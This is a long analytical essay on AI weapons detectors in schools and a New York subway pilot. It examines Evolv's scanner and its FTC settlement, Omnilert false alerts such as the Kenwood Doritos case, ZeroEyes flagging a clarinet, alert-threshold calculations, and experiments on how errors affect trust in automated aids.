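Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, had said that subways were "not a good use case" because of interference from the railway, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims*. The concern is physically plausible because Express measures very weak magnetic fields, and a station is full of moving steel and heavy electric currents. If the report is accurate, Evolv knew of a specific difference between the validated setting and the subway and mentioned it,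 but the city went ahead.

The pilot began on 27 July 2024 at Fulton Street station and moved between 20 stations over 30 days, as City Limits reported. The police performed 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alarms. They recovered 12 knives and no guns. Assuming that each knife came from one alert, there were 130 alerts in all, and their positive predictive value depends on what the police were looking for:

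| What counts as a real alert | Real alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife or a gun | 12 | 118 | 12 / 130 ≈ 9.2% |
| A gun | 0 | 130 | 0% |

The police published only the false alarm rate, 4.29%. This is far below the 25% in Spartanburg, perhaps because riders carried fewer laptops and binders than pupils do, or because the police used a low setting. Even so, only 9.2% of the alerts were correct, and the scanners would raise about 43,000 false alarms for every million passengers. The 9.2% is itself too high if some of the knives were ordinary pocket knives of no interest to the police.

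Finding no guns is weak evidence about whether the scanner can detect them. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, a perfect scanner would have had only about a one in four chance of meeting one in 2,749 scans. The pilot was also a poor test of how the scanner handles crowds. It averaged about 91 scans a day, by ArcaMax's calculation, while Express can supposedly screen 3,600 people an hour, or 91 in a minute and a half. The police did not disclose how long each check took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused.

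These figures changed few minds, which fits what Poortinga and Pidgeon found about people with firm views. Adams had called the pilot "very impressive" in late August, before the police released any counts. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers and had opposed the scanners from the start, called the results "objectively a failure". When the results came out, the police had not signed a contract with Evolv.

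Laptops have produced much worse ratios elsewhere. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* cites an investigation in which the television station NBC 5 counted more than 85,000 false alarms on laptops and five detected knives between August 2023 and April 2024, or more than 17,000 false alarms per knife.

### The FTC's order

In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv over its advertising and announced a settlement on the same day. By then Express was in more than 800 schools in 40 states. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items even if they stayed in a bag. The agency also objected to claims that Express was faster and more accurate than metal detectors and would cut labour costs by 70%.

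The complaint described the same trade-off that Spartanburg had found. At average settings, Express did not reliably detect guns and knives. At higher settings, up to half of its checks ended in a false alarm. In 2023, Evolv introduced an even more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but warned customers that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and might require extra staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that guards could divert harmless items by hand, which made Express resemble the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

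Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid no fine. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without competent and reliable evidence. Evolv replied that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). This is right in the narrow sense that the case concerned what Evolv had told its customers, but calling those claims false also meant alleging that the scanner did not live up to them.

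The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. These multi-year contracts had given them no right to cancel, and a school that left early could owe every remaining payment, as Holyoak (2024) noted in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. Holyoak, one of the FTC's five commissioners, supported the case but thought the agency had no legal power to rewrite contracts. Ferguson, another commissioner, thought it did, but only narrowly, because the order stopped future payments and refunded nothing.

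Few of the schools discussed here could use the new right, which covered contracts from 1 April 2022 to 30 June 2023. It excluded any district that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more units, or put in additional units more than 45 days after first using Express in a school. The FTC presumably reasoned that such buyers knew what they were getting. Charlotte, with scanners at 21 high schools and a second order for its middle schools, did not qualify. Utica, the district where the stabbing happened, did not qualify either unless it signed its contract after March 2022, when its board bought the scanners.

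Evolv must record which customers cancelled and give the FTC those records on request, but the order does not require anyone to publish a total. In Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, one buyer said he would keep the scanners and hoped to get more.

Evolv's growth suggests that its buyers had not lost trust. Its scanners were in 200 school buildings at the end of September 2022, just after Vice published the Charlotte emails. By the following March, after the Utica stabbing and the BBC's report on the missed knives, they were in more than 400, and that number doubled again before the FTC acted. Investors complained that Evolv had overstated how well Express worked, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $15 million to settle with them, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. Schools kept buying weapons detectors anyway,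 and Undark's February 2026 article on the trend was titled *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*.

Sales did not simply track the scanner's performance, for several reasons. Security vendors often see a surge of interest after school shootings, Blad reports, and some districts appear to have paid with temporary federal pandemic relief money. Administrators who defended the scanners mostly cited deterrence, which a false alarm doesn't disprove. The customer count also includes new buyers who have not yet seen the scanner flag a binder in their own lobby, and older customers who could not leave their contracts.

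## School cameras that took a snack bag and a clarinet for guns

Evolv's scanner measures metal and gives its operators no picture. Another kind of detector searches footage from a school's ordinary security cameras for guns in plain view. It can't find a pistol in a backpack, but binders in a closed bag don't set it off, and staff can catch obvious errors by looking at the image behind each alert before they call anyone. In the last three months of 2025, company reviewers still forwarded images of a snack bag at one school and a clarinet at another, and police went to both schools.

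### From camera frame to patrol car

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023. By the spring of 2024 it was running at all 165 of the district's schools, on cameras they already had. An alert goes through five steps on its way to the police:

1. The software searches still frames from the cameras for people and the objects around them.
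2. It draws a box around anything that might be a gun and gives a probability that it is one, as NewsChannel 5's *No metal detectors were in place during the shooting at Antioch High* explains.
3. If the probability is high enough, Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the image. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, they then discard it or forward it to the district.
4. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate the alert or cancel it.
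5. If they validate it, they notify the county police. After a cancellation nobody should do anything more, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only, in the district's words, "for awareness purposes".

The farther an object is from the camera, the less detail the software has. A camera with a 90-degree view covers a scene 2d metres across at a distance of d metres. If its images are 1,920 pixels wide, a 20 cm pistol seen from the side spans 1,920 × 0.2 / 2d = 192/d pixels, which is about 38 pixels at 5 metres and fewer than 10 at 20 metres. At 20 metres the trigger guard disappears, and little remains except a rough outline, the way light falls on the object and the way the person holds it. A hand closed around something small can look much the same whatever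 the object is.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a camera at Kenwood High School filmed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, eating Doritos outside with teammates after football practice.

Omnilert sent the district an alert at 7:04 p.m. The company's monitoring team had looked at an image of "what appeared to be a firearm" and forwarded it within seconds, spokesperson Blake Mitchell told The Baltimore Banner. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police department.

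By 7:06 three officials had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. They were the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and the police department's Maryland Safe Schools facilitator. So within two minutes the district and the police department each had someone who knew there was no gun.

Kenwood's principal, Kate Smith, did not know that the alert had been cancelled. She had opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the picture. State investigators later concluded that someone zooming in on the pupil's hand on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. Smith told them that this was roughly what happened, and that she learned of the cancellation only after a call to safety staff had failed and the police had reported the grounds clear.

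At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, Smith reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol car arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The description of an armed person that reached the patrol cars left out that a computer had picked out an object in a picture, and that three people had looked at the picture and dismissed it. Those facts might have made the officers doubt the message. The police department said its officers had acted proportionally on the information they had. That may be a fair defence of the officers, but it does little to defend the department, whose own representative had helped to cancel the alert.

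Smith's route to the police was also too slow to be much use as a backup. If the gun had been real and the safety office had validated the alert, the police would have heard about it at 7:06, eleven minutes before they heard through the principal.

Allen told reporters that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the Doritos bag. *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the lawsuit that Allen and three teammates later filed. They allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. They also allege that one officer said afterwards, "It's the Omnilert," and that another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

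The mistake seems to have been less obvious in the picture than it sounded to the public, who heard that a computer had taken a bag of crisps for a gun. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, and said that even now "it still looks like to most people like one". Allen disagreed after the police showed him the image: "In no sort of way did that look like ..." Omnilert would not release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't check.

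The people who handled the alert that evening are better evidence than either, because they didn't yet know what the object was. Omnilert's reviewers thought it might be a gun, and Smith was worried enough to report it, but the three safety officials dismissed the alert within two minutes. A trained person with a minute to look could evidently tell that it wasn't a gun, but not everyone would have been able to at a glance.

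### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints that the system was ineffective and that its algorithm singled out disadvantaged pupils and pupils of colour. Its report, published in November 2025, attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Contrary to the popular account, the report found that the software had not taken the bag itself for a threat, according to The Baltimore Banner.

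This explanation doesn't excuse the error, because the object in Allen's hand was harmless and teenagers outside a school often hold small things near their pockets. If a hand in that position is enough to trigger an alert, someone holding a phone or a drinks can could trigger one too.

The inspector general found that Omnilert "did not show any" bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender and looks only at a moving object. But Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that the system would flag a Black person walking a dog on the school grounds but not a white one. There is no public evidence for that, but the inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule it out, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors with dark skin, for example if a dark hand and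 a dark object blur together in poor light. Investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups to find out, and the press accounts of their report describe no such comparison.

Davis also doubted that the principal would have called the police about a group of white boys. That doubt is about the principal's judgement, so facts about the software can't settle it.

The findings on training were less favourable to the district. Officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before Omnilert went live, but had no attendance logs to prove it. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually. Even its spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, seemed unsure of the procedure, and a principal looking at what might be a gun could easily be unsure too. Onijala first said Smith had followed protocol by going to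 the school resource officer, then clarified on the Thursday after the incident that administrators should deal with the central safety office.

The inspector general also questioned how many people received alerts, and noted that the district loses control of them once the police are involved. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends its alerts only to the security team. "Principals are not security experts," its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner. Stoddard said that the county had never had a false positive, but he also described contacting parents when the system flagged pupils playing with toy weapons, so the county apparently doesn't count those alerts as false positives.

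The definition matters for Baltimore County's figures too. Matthews reports that Omnilert's reviewers discarded 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Taken together, these figures give:

| Stage | Out of 10,000 objects the software flags |
|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewers discard | 9,600 |
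| The district receives | 400 |
| The police need to know about | fewer than 4 |

Citing this report, the students' lawyers allege that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews objects that some of them involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Both have a point. If only real guns count as correct detections, and staff would call the police about every real gun, then the positive predictive value of a forwarded alert was below 1%. But flagging a realistic toy is a much more reasonable error than mistaking a snack for a gun, and the 99% figure counts both equally.

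The 1% also doesn't measure how often the police heard about an alert. Ten people in the police department received the Kenwood notification directly, yet that alert presumably counts among the 99% that needed no police, because the district had cancelled it.

The volume of alerts supports Stoddard's remark about principals. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands since 2023. Even 2,000 over two years would mean nearly three a day for the central safety office, but only about six a year for an average school. The central staff would get regular practice at dismissing harmless images, while a principal would see an alert about once every two months, showing a possible gun and one of the school's own pupils.

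### The district keeps the system

Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reported that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, stood by the system within days. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, called for a review and told the Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". A week later he praised the schools and the police for their response. In a joint statement with them, he mentioned cases in which Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes but described none of them.

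They agreed on training as the remedy. The district retrained all its administrators in November 2025, and the police reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. The inspector general recommended further training twice a year, a review of who receives alerts, and use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. The district promised to adopt all of these recommendations. The changes could make a cancelled alert less likely to reach the police, but they would not make the software less likely to flag a snack bag.

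Omnilert soon raised another false alarm, which brought the police to Parkville High School at about 5 p.m. The AI Incident Database dates it to 7 November, two days after the district held a safety update meeting for staff. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) reports that a police supervisor asked for a search "out of an abundance of caution" and that staff moved the pupils to a safe area. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that the officers found no weapon. Neither outlet identifies the object or mentions officers stopping any pupil. The new procedure failed within days if the district's staff had cancelled this alert, but if they had validated it, the procedure worked and the staff following it were wrong.

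The district did not cancel its three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, which runs until 2027. The district said the system had worked as intended at Kenwood, because the software flagged a possible gun and the safety office ruled it out. From the district's point of view, the failure was that a principal missed a text message. Training can address that, so the district had little reason to trust the software less.

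On 17 November 2026 the four boys, Allen, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. No court has ruled on their claims. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law alleges in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. The boys also accuse the police of unlawful searches and Omnilert of negligence. According to the complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (2026), the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This claim goes further than the inspector general's finding that the district had a protocol but had trained people poorly in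 it.

The plaintiffs want damages and a court order. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the order would stop the county from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. They are therefore asking for better handling of false alarms rather than an outright ban, and the district says it has already provided this.

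Omnilert's liability is a harder question, because other people made decisions between its alert and the handcuffing. In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), the law professor Michele Gilman says the boys will have to prove a direct link between the product and the harm. But she adds that what the school and the police did afterwards doesn't "necessarily erase" the company's own negligence.

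Allen said in the week of the incident that he still felt comfortable going to school but would stay indoors after practice. A month later, according to Davis, he was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. One false alarm had been enough to change his behavior at school. The district had already dealt with a great many, but nearly all went no further than an official looking at a picture on a screen, and the pupils pictured may never have known.

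### A gun the cameras missed

Nine months before Kenwood, the same software had failed to detect a real gun. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire with a pistol in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old pupil, Josselin Corea Escalante, and wounded another before shooting himself. The district had installed Omnilert in all its schools in February 2024, but it raised no alert before the shooting.

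The district and the company gave different reasons. A district spokesman, Sean Braisted, said the gunman was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). ABC 17 News reported that Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. Omnilert later blamed the district's choice of which cameras to connect, and pointed out that the same camera had raised an alert when police officers drew their guns afterwards. The company said this proved the system was "fully functional", as quoted in WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*.

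It proves that the software was running and could recognise a gun somewhere in that camera's view, but not that it could have recognised a pistol where the gunman was. Both explanations may describe the same problem, since a pistol that covers only a handful of pixels is barely visible to anyone. A guard watching the same video might well have missed it too, so this was probably not an obvious error in the sense used here, although most people will see a gun detector that gives no alert during a shooting as a plain failure.

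After this miss, the Nashville district connected Omnilert to more cameras and added another gun detection system in its middle and high schools. Utica removed Evolv's scanners from its high school after the stabbing there. The explanations the two districts accepted may explain much of the difference. Nashville's was a badly placed camera, which a district can fix. Utica's investigators concluded that the scanner was not designed to detect knives, so moving it would not have helped. Still, the additional system suggests that Nashville no longer wanted to depend on Omnilert alone. Braisted had said after the shooting that "one system alone is not going to keep people safe."

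Connecting more cameras also leads to more false alarms, because each one adds thousands of hours of video of pupils holding phones, drinks and snacks. If a district doubles its cameras and the new ones cover similar scenes, it should expect about twice as many false alarms.

A student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert and its installer in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, distance, lighting and the visibility of the weapon limit the system. The court has not decided the case. NIST recommends that every accuracy figure come with a description of the conditions to which it applies. If the allegation is true, the district lacked that description.

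### A clarinet in a school corridor

Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, uses a rival product, ZeroEyes, which also searches live video for guns. The software sends suspicious images to the company's headquarters, where a person decides whether the weapon looks real. On 9 December 2025 it flagged a pupil in a corridor, a ZeroEyes reviewer passed the image on, and the school went into lockdown.

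Police heard that a man in camouflage was in the building with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". An officer searched the classrooms but found nobody matching the description and heard no commotion, according to Zalaznick in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*. Dispatchers then called back to say that someone had looked more closely at the image and the suspected weapon might be a band instrument.

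The pupil was holding a clarinet and wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* cites the police report for these details. The school's message to families mentioned a pupil "holding a musical instrument as if it were a weapon" but left out the costume. Kylee Ciullo, a parent who supports ZeroEyes, complained that this omission made the system look foolish. "It wasn't a child in street clothes," she said. Other parents were joking about what would happen if someone brought a tuba.

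Much of the ridicule thus arose because the school had left out a detail. Taking a clarinet for a rifle makes a computer sound useless, but the response sounds cautious once we know that a reviewer was worried about a figure in a tactical vest aiming something long and dark down a school corridor. Ciullo, who already believed in the technology, took the incident as a sign that it worked, much as Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents interpreted news about modified food to fit their existing views.

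The superintendent said the safety system had worked as intended. Omnilert and the Baltimore County schools had said the same about Kenwood. There is a serious argument for this defence, which is that nobody can be sure from a picture, and that it's better to send the police to a clarinet than to ignore a rifle.

### When an alert is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a way to test that argument. Suppose that a reviewer thinks the probability of a real gun is p. Raising an alert is a mistake if there is no gun, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent is a mistake if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the harm that an alert would have prevented. The alert is the better choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

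p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Let the harm from an hour's lockdown be 1 unit, and the harm from a missed gun be 1,000. The second number could be much higher if every gun led to a shooting that an alert would prevent, but most guns in schools are never fired, and some alerts would come too late. With these numbers the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a reviewer should raise the alarm even if 999 out of 1,000 such images turn out to be harmless. The chance of a gun is surely above that threshold when a figure seems to be shouldering a rifle, so under these assumptions the superintendent is right, and a sensible policy will occasionally lead to a lockdown over a clarinet.

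Besides causing a lockdown, a false alarm sends armed officers towards someone they believe has a gun. If this leads to a death once in 2,000 false alarms, and a death counts as 10,000 units, that adds an average of 5 units per false alarm. If we add 4 more for the distress of pupils held at gunpoint, C_false becomes 10.

False alarms may also lead people to ignore later alerts, an effect that experiments on warning systems have examined. Suppose that after a notorious false alarm, staff across a district are one percentage point less likely to act on each of the next five real alerts. The expected number of extra misses is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. At 1,000 units per miss, that adds another 50 units to the expected loss.

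| What the cost of a false alarm includes | C_false | C_miss | Probability above which an alert pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown only | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Lockdown and armed police | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Lockdown, armed police and ignored alerts | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |

All these costs are invented, and someone who values them differently will get a different threshold. But if each false alarm causes k extra misses on average, the threshold can never fall below k/(1 + k), however bad a shooting is. For k = 0.05, that minimum is 4.8%. With only the first two kinds of cost, the threshold would fall towards zero as C_miss grew. The extra misses prevent this because they make the cost of a false alarm rise along with C_miss. So the fear of missing a gun is itself a reason to avoid false alarms, if false alarms really do make people ignore real ones.

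The rule also needs an accurate value for p. The 90% that the software allegedly reported at Kenwood would clear every threshold in the table, but a score of 90% need not mean that nine out of ten such objects are guns. Suppose that half of the objects in the training images were guns, and that the score was accurate among those images. A gun is then nine times as likely as a harmless object to look like this. If only one in 10,000 of the objects that the cameras pick out at a school is a gun, the odds that this one is a gun are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%, which is below even the lowest threshold. Baltimore County's record gives some reason to suspect such a gap, since fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district needed the police.

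The human reviewers are there to close that gap. They can notice that the boys are sitting around after practice with snacks, which a score for a single object leaves out. But they are under pressure to pass images on, because they have seconds to decide, the software has already drawn a box around the object, and a missed gun would be far worse for them than a false alarm. Omnilert's reviewers could also expect the district to check the image again. Mitchell's word for what they had done was "verified", which seems to have meant only that the image looked enough like a gun to leave the decision to someone else.

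That was fine as long as somebody else did decide. The right threshold for an alert depends on what the alert sets in motion. If a safety official only looks at a picture for a minute, a false alarm does almost no harm, and the reviewers should forward anything remotely suspicious. If the alert brings patrol cars, the threshold should be far higher. Baltimore County's procedure set a low bar for showing a picture to the safety office and a high one for calling the police. But the district sent the same low-bar alert to the principal, who could set off the police response without going through the safety office. Once three officials had cancelled the alert, the chance of a gun was close to zero, and no plausible weighing of a missed gun against a false alarm would justify sending armed officers. "Working as intended" is therefore a reasonable description of the alert at 7:04 but not of what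 happened at 7:17.

The clarinet is a harder case, because the reviewer may have had good reason for concern. If the reviewer put the chance of a real rifle at one in five, an alert was justified on every row of the table. But the reviewer could first have asked a colleague for a second opinion or telephoned the school's front office, where someone would presumably have known that it was dress-up day. If such a check takes a minute and always exposes a false alarm, the choice between checking first and calling the police at once follows the same rule, with the harm from a minute's delay in place of C_miss. If that harm is 50 units, the reviewer should call at once only when the probability of a gun exceeds 60/(60 + 50), or about 55%, so at one in five the reviewer should check first. If it is 500, because a gunman in a corridor full of children can kill several of them in a minute, the threshold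 falls to about 11% and the reviewer should call at once.

So the defence depends mostly on how much harm one minute can do, which may be a great deal if someone is already aiming a rifle. It is weaker on whether one in five was a sensible estimate. The dispatchers learned nothing new about the school before they corrected the report. According to the police, the correction came from a closer look at pictures the cameras had already taken.

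## Experiments on what one error does to trust

The threshold calculation for the clarinet used an invented number for how often a notorious false alarm makes staff ignore later alerts. Psychologists have measured parts of this effect in experiments where people work with an aid that errs at moments the researchers choose. They find that an error usually lowers trust more than a success raises it, and that errors on easy cases are especially damaging. There is much less evidence that one error makes people stop using a system.

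### Errors on easy cases

In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments on obvious errors by an automated aid. People used the aid to detect targets, some of which were easier to spot than others. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. The second compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that erred on both kinds, and varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

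People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less on the difficult ones, where they most needed help, and disagreed with it more often. They also began to report targets on weaker evidence and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. In the first experiment this distrust was badly misplaced, because the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones.

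When an aid makes a mistake they would have avoided, people seem to reason that it must be worse than they are, and so can't help with cases that are too hard for them. This reasoning works well for judging other people, since someone who can't add 7 and 5 is unlikely to be good at calculus.

Some invented numbers show how much a single easy error can matter to someone who reasons this way. Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to be good or poor. The user believes that a good aid gets 0.1% of easy cases and 20% of hard cases wrong, while a poor one gets 5% and 40% wrong. By Bayes' rule, each error changes the odds that the aid is poor:

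new odds = old odds × (poor aid's error rate / good aid's error rate)

An error on a hard case doubles the odds that the aid is poor, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. An error on an easy case multiplies the odds by 50, raising the probability from 50% to 98%. About six errors on hard cases would raise it as much.

So a rational user with these beliefs could give up on an aid after one obvious error. One of those beliefs, that machines and people find the same cases easy, is questionable. A scanner that senses metal can mistake a binder for a gun and still detect a pistol that no guard could see inside a closed bag. If good and poor aids were equally likely to make the easy error, it would not be evidence of how the aid handles hard cases, though the user would still learn to expect more false alarms over binders.

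Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study whose laboratory experiments found strong evidence that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans. As a result, they infer too much from AI's failures on tasks that people find easy and from its successes on tasks that people find hard. The second mistake could lead a school official who is buying a scanner, and sees it find a gun inside a closed bag, to assume that it can also recognise a binder.

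*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) compared obvious misses with more excusable ones. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants looked at 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Müller placed red highlights by hand to mark everyone an AI had supposedly detected. A miss was "plausible" if the person without a highlight was small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and "implausible" if the person was in plain sight. Participants rated the AI's work from 0 to 100.

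Participants rated the AI 95.0 on average when it found everyone, 66.2 when it made a plausible (excusable) miss and 53.9 when it made an implausible (obvious) one. Plausible misses therefore lowered the average rating by 28.8 points, and implausible misses lowered it by a further 12.3. Even when the missed person was barely visible, ratings were only about 70.

Danger may account for part of those 12.3 points. The people the AI missed in plain sight tended to be closer to the train, and position affected the ratings more than any other factor. A plausible miss scored 36.3 on average if the person was on the tracks within 40 metres, but 81.9 if they were off the tracks and more than 80 metres away. For people on the tracks and close to the train, plausible misses even scored lower than implausible ones, which averaged 44.9. Participants evidently cared about what an error could lead to as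 well as how obvious it was, even though a video had told them that the AI could not assess danger.

Participants rated the AI higher when it missed someone in only two of the ten images, but their ratings did not differ significantly between misses in three images and misses in all ten. They also rated a whole sequence lower than the average of their ratings for its images. For implausible misses, the sequence rating was 53.9 and the image average was 69.0. A few bad images apparently outweighed the good ones. But participants were rating performance rather than trust, and someone who gives an AI 54 out of 100 might still want it used on the train.

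### Misses and false alarms

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found no clear difference between the effects of false alarms and misses, but Müller cites several studies in which false alarms harmed trust and performance more. Müller also notes that most studies of this kind used difficult detection tasks. People may never notice a miss in these tasks, but they always have to attend to a false alarm.

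Müller's participants could see every error, and they judged misses more harshly than false alarms. In the second experiment, with 33 new participants, misses averaged 65.3 and false alarms 78.8. The obvious explanation is that a missed person could die, while a false alarm only makes the train brake. This fits the results for errors away from the tracks, where misses scored lower than false alarms when the errors were close to the train, but not when they were farther away.

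The third experiment combined misses and false alarms. The score was 71.5 with misses alone and 65.1 with both. Adding a false alarm to a miss therefore lowered the score by 6.4 points, whereas a false alarm on its own had lowered it by 16.3 in the previous experiment. If this holds for trust as well, an error lowers trust less when the system has already made a bad one.

Whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm to trust probably depends on who sees it and how it affects them. Guards at a school entrance see mostly false alarms, so they are more like the people in the older studies. Parents who hear about a stabbing know about the miss and its consequences, as Müller's participants did. This may help explain why Utica removed its scanners from the high school after a stabbing, while Charlotte kept the same scanners despite many false alarms.

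### How many successes offset one failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every trial. They showed 75 people a series of 150 pictures and later asked them, in each of 40 trials, which of two pictures they had seen. Each person answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and gave a final answer. The screen then showed whether the final answer was correct, and the person rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

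| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust two to four times as much as good advice raised it. Trust fell most when people changed a correct answer because of the aid's advice. People who ignored the bad advice and answered correctly lost less trust. The Baltimore County officials who cancelled the Kenwood alert within two minutes were in a similar position, since as far as they could tell the error had done no harm.

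These averages allow a rough calculation of how many successes offset one failure. Take a user who always remembers the right picture and ignores bad advice. Each success adds 1.2 points and each failure removes 3.7, so it takes 3.7 / 1.2, or about three successes, to make up for one failure. If the aid is right in a share r of trials, trust stays level when:

r × 1.2 = (1 − r) × 3.7

This gives r = 3.7 / 4.9, or about 76%. If the user instead follows the bad advice every time, each failure subtracts 5.0 points. It then takes about four successes to offset one failure, so the aid must be right about 81% of the time.

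The calculation can be compared with the trust that people reported after the last trial:

| Aid's reliability | Successes and failures in 40 trials | Calculated change, user ignores bad advice | Average trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28 and 12 | −10.8 | 56.6 |
| 80% | 32 and 8 | +8.8 | 73.8 |
| 90% | 36 and 4 | +28.4 | 81.6 |

According to the calculation, trust should end 19.6 points higher with each step up in reliability. The actual difference was 17.2 points between the first two groups but only 7.8 between the last two. Simple addition probably fails at the highest reliability because trust levels off with experience, and someone who already trusts the aid at 80 out of 100 has little room to trust it more.

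Failures can reduce trust much more than this. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Whenever a fault occurred, an aid suggested a diagnosis, and the students could check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. For one group, the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses before it failed. For another group, everything was the same except that the aid also failed at the very start.

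The early failure sharply reduced trust, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust then recovered slowly, and the researchers concluded that about 20 successes were needed to compensate fully for the one failure. When the aid failed again at the end, trust fell less than it had the first time. In the group that had seen no early failure, trust rose at first, then dropped sharply at the end to slightly below where it had started.

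The difference between three successes and 20 shows that no fixed number of successes makes up for one failure. Yang's participants saw the aid fail every few trials, and each failure could affect only one picture. Participants in the spacecraft simulation had seen their aid only succeed in training, so an early failure gave them more reason to change their minds about it. The two experiments also used different rating scales, and participants in the spacecraft study rated their trust only once every half hour.

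*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* describes an experiment in which 35 students matched rotated images over 60 trials with help from an automated aid. Trust fell most when a student chose the wrong image and the aid confirmed the choice. A school's weapons scanner makes a similar error when it stays silent as a guard waves through a pupil with a hidden knife. The guard may lose more trust in the scanner after this than after a false alarm over a lunch box, but only if somebody later finds the knife.

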